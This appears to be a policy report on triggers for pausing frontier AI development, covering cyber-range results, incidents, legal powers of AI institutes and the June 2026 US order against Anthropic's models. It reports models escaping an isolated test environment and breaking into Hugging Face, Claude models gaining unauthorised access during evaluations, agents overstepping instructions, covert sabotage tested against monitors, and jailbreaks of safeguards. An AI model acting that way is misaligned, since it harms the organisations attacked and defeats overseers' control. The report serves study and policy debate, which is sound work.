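Tests also become too easy to tell the best models apart. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks every time, even with the token limit, so those tasks can't measure how much more it can do. The Zero Energy range was supposed to fix this. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

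A trigger fixed beforehand has to name a test or a level of ability, which is hard to choose when estimates of progress change quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. A rule written in November to catch only exceptional models a year later could easily have set a threshold that every frontier model would cross.

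### From a test result to severe harm

The Last Ones test has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them.

Zero Energy supports a stronger claim, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several qualifications. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team. UK AISI had turned off one Windows defence that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

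Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A simulation therefore doesn't always make an attack look easier than it would be in practice.

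Successful attacks on weak networks can do a lot of damage. In late November, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants without many online services for days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes the attack as AI-assisted, but the government had not said who was behind it. The attack does not show that a frontier model would add to such damage.

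The larger gap is that UK AISI tests models without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. A customer could cause the harm only if somebody got around those safeguards. The December 2025 announcement reported that every system UK AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

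The harm should also be measured net of the models' benefits. UK AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its research platform, and found and fixed several. Defenders would lose some of that help in a pause, although a pause on training would leave them the models they already have.

### Whether rivals can do the same

The evidence for this premise is good for hacking ability. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, the same score as the older version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

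In summer 2026 UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the shorter gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, a model with similar hacking skills could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects this to happen during 2027. The forecast could still be too early, because a joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models.

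A model's tendency to overstep its instructions depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In UK AISI's tests, the rate was zero for GPT-5.5 and 29.2% for Astra, though both models came from the same company. A high rate in one developer's model is therefore weak grounds for stopping a rival, unless the rival's models have misbehaved too.

The short lag also supports the claim that others will soon have the ability, and that withholding one model therefore delays its spread by only a few months. But if the developers of open-weight models keep working while the leading companies pause, then after 4 to 7 months open-weight models will reach the level that triggered the pause, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove their safeguards. A long pause would therefore have to bind those developers as well, though a short one could still give defenders time to patch their systems.

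### Whether something narrower would do

OpenAI has in effect accepted the first two premises about Astra but rejected this one. It judged that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It then released the model with stronger safeguards and monitoring.

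British officials also responded to Zero Energy with narrower measures. The NCSC told organisations to patch flaws within hours, take systems off the internet where they could, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. After its own incident, UK AISI stopped all related evaluations, then began restricting internet access in its ranges and adding real-time monitoring. Neither body called for a wider stop.

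Measures like these seem adequate so far against misuse of a closed model, or at least nobody has shown that they aren't. A developer can vet users, monitor their activity and withdraw access. It can be hard even to establish that a safeguard has failed, as the dispute over the alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 shows. But a developer loses most of this control once a model's weights are public or stolen, and withholding one model doesn't limit access to a rival's.

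The evidence is mixed on how well safeguards work against models that overstep on their own. OpenAI told Astra to covertly sabotage simulated company systems. A specialised monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions almost always caught it. The alarm system the company uses in practice did less well, and sometimes rated the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. UK AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

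As of December 2026, this looks like the weakest of the five premises when applied to hacking. It would become much stronger if developers properly adopted the narrower measures and they still failed, so a trigger might reasonably require evidence of such a failure as well as a test result.

### Whether to stop training as well

Some harm occurs before a model is released. OpenAI writes that a model with Astra's skills needs safeguards during development and before deployment, against malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. UK AISI similarly concluded from July's events that capable agents can do damage in an internal research setting that the public never sees.

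The agents in UK AISI's July incident ran on models that already existed, so stopping training would have left them running. A more fitting response would be a pause on internal use, or perhaps only on tests that combine open internet access with disabled safeguards.

A training stop would also not fully freeze capabilities, because a finished model can do more with a larger token budget or better supporting software. UK AISI found that raising the token budget changes both its measure of a model's ability and its estimate of how fast the frontier is moving.

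A training stop can prevent the next jump in capability. The July model, Sol, did not solve Zero Energy, but the September model, Astra, solved it in every completed run. If defenders need a year to prepare for another such jump, better safeguards on the current model won't give them that time.

Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10–13, that OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and that the result became public on December 1. A result published after release can only be a reason to stop training the next model. Nobody has measured that model's abilities, so the argument for stopping depends on a forecast of them.

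### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

Several of these objections don't apply to real incidents. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the OpenAI models under test (GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one) were running with reduced refusals. According to the security-training company SANS, the models' isolated environment had one way out, an internal server for software packages. The models escaped through it, then used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's production systems.

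The target was real, so nobody can object that it was a simulation or that the testers had made it too easy. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own evaluations, after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. UK AISI's incident came to light on July 28. Models from two rival developers had therefore exceeded their authority on real systems, which supports the premise about rivals better than any single simulation does.

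The incident still has weaknesses as grounds for a pause. A rate can't be calculated from one break-in without knowing how many similar evaluations passed without trouble. UK AISI's 10 of 122 runs does give a rate, but only for a single challenge under unusual conditions. OpenAI's containment was also partly at fault, and a company with better containment could fairly ask why it should stop. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted model files and monitoring of every run in which the model could use tools. A pause would have to improve on these narrower measures. They may not be enough, because OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model again got around security safeguards.

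An institute would also have to hear about incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI confirmed its part later. If the intruders had gone unnoticed, the evidence would have been in OpenAI's logs, and Britain has no mandatory incident reporting that would get such logs to UK AISI. If an incident could stop the whole industry, developers would have a strong reason to describe it as a minor configuration error.

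A series of similar incidents at several developers is probably the strongest evidence an institute could get about hacking or about models that exceed their authority. With biological weapons, the incident itself might be the catastrophe, so a trigger has to be based on tests, despite their faults.

### False alarms and misses

An institute can declare a pause over a model that doesn't warrant one (a false alarm) or fail to declare one over a model that does (a miss). Moving the threshold for declaring a pause reduces one error and increases the other.

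Suppose that tolerable models succeed in 20% of runs on some range and dangerous ones in 50%, and that the institute runs each model ten times. These rates are invented, but the error rates follow from them:

| Successes in 10 needed for a declaration | Tolerable models that set it off | Dangerous models that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 62% | 1% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 5% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 17% |
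| 5 or more | 3% | 38% |
| 6 or more | Under 1% | 62% |

With a threshold of four, the second version of Mythos Preview would have triggered a pause and the first would not, although the evidence that the two versions differ is weak.

With 40 runs and a threshold of 14 successes, both error rates fall to about 2%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per successful run, 40 runs on Zero Energy would cost less than $7,000, so cost is a poor reason to base a pause on only ten. But extra runs reduce only the errors that come from chance. If the model recognises the test, or the router gives it a head start, the result of 40 runs will be more precise but still wrong.

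Dangerous models are also presumably rare. If an institute tests 24 models a year and one of them is dangerous, then with ten runs and a threshold of four it can expect almost three false alarms a year and slightly less than one correct alarm. About three-quarters of its declarations would be mistaken. With 40 runs, the share falls to about a third. Requiring several institutes to agree might lower it further. Companies might not accept even a third if each declaration stopped the whole industry.

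Somebody also has to decide what counts as dangerous. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for its newest biology tests is difficult. It chose several thresholds provisionally, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. An institute would have to defend a similar judgment against companies with billions of dollars at stake.

How sure should it be? Let *L* be the loss from carrying on when all five premises hold, *C* the cost of a pause when at least one of them fails, and *p* the probability that all five hold. A pause is worth declaring when

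$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, then *p* is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At that probability, a pause is still the better choice under the formula if carrying on wrongly (*L*) would be more than about twice as bad as stopping wrongly (*C*). People who demand proof of every premise are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a missed danger would do little harm, and people who would stop the industry over one alarming result are assuming the same about a needless pause. An institute's tests can help to estimate *p*, but weighing *L* against *C* is part of the decision to pause.

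## What each institute can legally order

UK AISI and CAISI can't order a pause, however strong their evidence. The European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, can take a model off the EU market and fine its developer, but it probably can't stop a developer from training a new model.

The relevant powers are demanding information, demanding access to a model, publishing findings, recommending a response, restricting a model and imposing fines. UK AISI can only publish and recommend, neither of which needs a special statute.

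### UK AISI

No act of Parliament sets out the duties or powers of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It is legally part of its parent department, and a company that refuses its requests breaks no law. UK AISI can only persuade companies, although it describes itself as combining "the authority of government" with the agility of the private sector.

In February 2026 an MP asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether he planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he replied that its access to unreleased models was unparalleled globally. He said he had seen no reason to think that redesigning the institute would improve that access, but he would keep the question under review. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reports a second reason,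 that the government can regulate quickly if things go wrong.

The first reason became much weaker in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It also concerned only access, and even perfect access would not let the institute halt a release. In a June debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, that Anthropic had released the model anyway, and that the institute should have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own sectors. The government had given much the same answer in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

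British policy relies on existing regulators to act on a finding, but they have little power to act before a release. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked at the February hearing which of them could block an AI system from deployment, Narayan named the legal conditions on automated decision-making and said that most other regimes check compliance after release. She pointed out that, unlike medicines, AI needs no prior approval in Britain, and he replied that AI was more like the internet. It isn't obvious which regulator would deal with a model that could escape its developer's control, and Narayan named none that could stop its training. Ministers may have emergency powers, but the institute can't invoke them.

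### CAISI

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, sets standards but does not regulate. Companies follow NIST's standards because they find them useful, or because a statute, regulator or contract has made them binding. CAISI can't compel a developer to fix a fault, and nobody has a legal duty to act on its findings. Since CAISI may no longer publish its assessments, a developer that ignored a warning might not face embarrassment.

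The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, administers export controls and used them against Anthropic in June, but CAISI does not have that power.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the main duties: the company must evaluate and attack its own model to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027. Nearly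 all the models that matter for a pause are newer, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

The mildest power is to request information. *Article 91*, on the European Commission's website, requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to answer. Each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission can also test a model. Article 92, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows this if the information from a request is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand access to the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the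 testers' activity. A provider that refuses access risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The published terms of the British and American agreements contain nothing comparable.

Then there are measures against the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

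- steps to comply with the provider's basic duties under the Act;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Only the second depends on an evaluation. As the law is worded, the Commission could request a recall without testing the model, though it would probably struggle to defend that in court.

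The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A large developer might lose less money by paying the fine than by complying. For example, a company that earned 20% of its turnover in the EU, mostly from one model, would lose far more than 3% of its turnover if it recalled that model for a year. But the Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing, and few European businesses would want to keep buying a model after the Commission had requested its recall.

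Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. The July regulation lets it act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

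This is the closest thing in the EU's AI rules to a fast order based on a test result. The second condition is its main weakness, because a model could be dangerous even if its developer has done everything the Act requires. This might be rare, since developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks, and a plainly dangerous release suggests that they haven't.

### Qualified alerts

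The AI Office has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may not have ties to a provider that could affect their independence. The panel can send the Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a specific risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
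2. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it, so the deadline can slip.
3. The Office either closes the alert or starts a response, which may be an information request, an evaluation or a measure against the model. Before starting one, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit.

This power resembles a trigger more than the others covered here, because people outside the companies make a finding and the Office, which has legal powers, must respond by a deadline. But the Office may respond by closing the alert or sending a questionnaire, so an alert guarantees only that the Office will consider acting.

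The panel also depends on the Office to get information from developers. A third of the panel's members must support a request, and the Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel can presumably also use published results, including UK AISI's. A British finding might then lead to a recall in the EU, even though no British body has a comparable power.

### Whether the Act reaches training

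Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as archived by ETO AGORA, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission says the same in its summary of the Act. Apollo Research interprets the exclusion as covering early experiments, pre-training and post-training (the later stage in which developers refine a model). If that is right, the Commission can't order a developer to stop training an unreleased model, even if its test results are alarming.

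Some evidence suggests that the rules also apply before a model's release. According to the legal database Lexis+, the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties, such as notification, relate to the development stage. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8).

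These positions may be less opposed than they seem. A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU has to assess risks and keep records while training it, or the developer will breach the Act on the day of release. But having to do this during training does not mean having to stop. The strongest case for a training halt under the Act would involve a model that is already on the market and still being trained. The Commission could perhaps require a halt as a mitigation measure, but the developer could then start training a new model.

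The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. Recital 97 exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty by itself, and Apollo Research considers it uncertain how the Act treats general-purpose models used internally.

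Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A developer might argue that it applies to a model built only to do AI research and never sold. Exempting such a model would be a problem, because it could contribute more to recursive self-improvement than anything on the market.

### Whether it reaches every developer at once

Article 93 refers to "the model", and the rule on interim measures refers to "a provider". To pause releases across the industry, the Commission would therefore need a separate decision for each company, backed by evidence about that company's model. Alarming results for GPT-6 Astra would not show that Anthropic had broken the Act. The companies could also challenge the decisions separately. If the Commission recalled one company's model months before its rivals', that company would in effect be pausing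 alone.

Even simultaneous recalls would apply only to the EU market. An American developer could still sell the model at home and use it to build the next one.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has shown that it can at least question many companies at once. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The safety inquiry may be much smaller, because Mondaq reports that the 30-odd companies received the copyright questions and an unspecified number of leading developers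 received the safety ones. cash.ch names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled each letter a "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 contains no such option for models, so the title probably understates the obligation to respond.

On September 11, after a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), however, the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, so its legal powers exceeded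 its ability to produce evidence.

The Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies in October. By early December it had apparently not used these powers to open formal proceedings, fine a provider or take a model off the market. It is generally willing to act against American technology companies, and in July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. But that law concerns competition, and withdrawing a widely used AI model would disrupt many European businesses at once.

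### The other national institutes

Like the British institute, those in Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia test, research and advise. As of early 2026, none of them could compel a developer to do anything. South Korea's institute can't either, but the science ministry can investigate suspected breaches of the country's AI Basic Act and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

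The table gives the position in December 2026 for the first three bodies and in early 2026 for the rest.

| Body | Demand information or access | Publish or recommend | Restrict a model | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Both | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | No | Recommend only | No | No |
| EU AI Office, through the Commission | Both | Both, subject to business secrets | Yes, one provider at a time, on the EU market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
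| Japan | No; the government can investigate and give guidance | Both | No | No |
| South Korea | No; the ministry can demand information | Both | No; the ministry can order a company to stop a breach | No; the ministry can, up to 30 million won |
| Canada | No | Both | No | No |
| Singapore | No | Both | No | No |
| Australia | No | Both | No | No |

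## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

CAISI can't restrict a model, but the Commerce Department, which houses it, has at least acted as if it can. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched them off for everyone that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, no earlier government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

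### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had also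 approved the release.

Some officials were already considering export controls for a different reason. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, reports that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and officials say they waited days for the names. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked that company's access. A person close to Anthropic denies that it withheld any partner's name.

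Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the administration on Thursday, June 11. He was answering a request for feedback, according to a Politico account relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. On Friday, Dario Amodei joined three calls with senior officials, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that they had misunderstood the flaw.

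The officials wanted Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, but one of them told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to do so and failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay supporting a government power to block dangerous releases, yet his company refused the voluntary pause.

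Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the requirement applied until further notice and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

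Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration knew this and wanted the model taken offline for everyone. That may be right, but the total shutdown still depended on Anthropic's inability to verify nationality. A developer that could check passports might have complied with the same order and kept serving American customers.

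### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, argued the administration's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

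Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same ones when Anthropic repeated the exercise with them. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every other model it tried could do the same, and it names eight, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

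Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers got out of the model seems more credible than the administration's. It names the models compared, so others could contradict it, while the administration's public descriptions are vague. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company. But Anthropic had a lot to lose, and its June 12 statement did not mention the exploit code it acknowledged on June 30.

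These comparisons can't show what else the same technique might unlock, which may have worried officials more than the flaws in Amazon's report. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the technique gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Testers could have investigated this, but probably not in the day or so between Jassy's warning and the letter.

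### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, after daily online meetings. With the government's help, the company trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until June 30, when the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

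Anthropic had meanwhile promised to give designated government agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to assign staff to work with the testers and to provide computing power for their research. The order concerned one flaw, but it ended with Anthropic voluntarily committing to give government testers more access in general.

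Nobody had published the conditions for lifting the order, and officials seem to have had several in mind. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the government's defences hardened first. Another told the Washington Post that Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable against jailbreaks. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria he would use and who would decide. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

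### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence when there is a risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The resulting "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making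 equipment from reaching particular customers in China, and that public restrictions often follow.

Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, although the regulation he cited concerns a short list of adversaries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

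The main objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export. Export rules apply when somebody sends a controlled item abroad, or releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which probably would not have been needed if BIS already had that power.

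Two replies are open to the government:

- *Distillation.* A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If laborious extraction is not a release in one case, it is hard to see why it should be in the other.
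- *Outputs.* Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled "technology", for instance if they contain information necessary to develop software for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any such outputs.

The objection looks strong against the order as written, which paused the release but may have been unlawful. It would be weaker against a narrower order covering only the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit with export law. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so that order would have restricted some of Anthropic's foreign employees and left the public service running.

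The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in 4817(b)(2)(B). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee there had been no interagency review. He said "is informed" letters don't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

No court has settled these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped its claims. A short order can apparently end before a judge rules on it, but a six-month pause order would probably last long enough for a ruling.

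### What CAISI did

CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people the president listens to. Politico names seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic began the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

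Kessler described a bigger role for CAISI. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said assessments are handled elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI.

Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied facts about the model and others decided how to respond. It seems less likely that CAISI prompted the order by finding the safeguards inadequate. The government had reportedly approved the release a few days earlier, and Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase. CAISI could not publish an assessment to confirm or correct it because, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts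 it* notes, officials had reportedly banned it from doing so days after the president's June 2 order.

The most important finding appears to have come from a private company, and senior officials made a decision based on it within about a day. CAISI's tests probably mattered more in the negotiations over lifting the order, but even there Transformer credits Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with pressing Commerce to reopen access.

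### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its next generation of models the same month without receiving a letter. It previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, released the models on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes it as calling this a "short-term step" towards broader availability within weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable. The administration later approved the release, and Transformer reports that CAISI was again only peripherally involved.

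OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, which must have made the request harder to refuse. When Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that any company tempted to skip the voluntary route had now seen that BIS could restrict its models. That threat leaves companies little real choice about following the voluntary framework, at least for releases.

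Two leading developers were thus holding back new models at the end of June, but on different terms, and neither had agreed to wait because the other was waiting.

### How close this came to a pause

The case shows that a government can act on a trigger fast enough. The administration went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, without a new statute. It could do so because the models ran on Anthropic's own systems or those of its cloud partners, so a government could not shut down open-weight models as quickly.

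The order's narrow scope undermined its purpose as a pause on release. It covered two models from one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws right away. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that this is why the restriction was so hard to sustain.

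The order also took Mythos away from defenders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that some allied governments had been using it to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile and argues that it undercuts AI safety globally.

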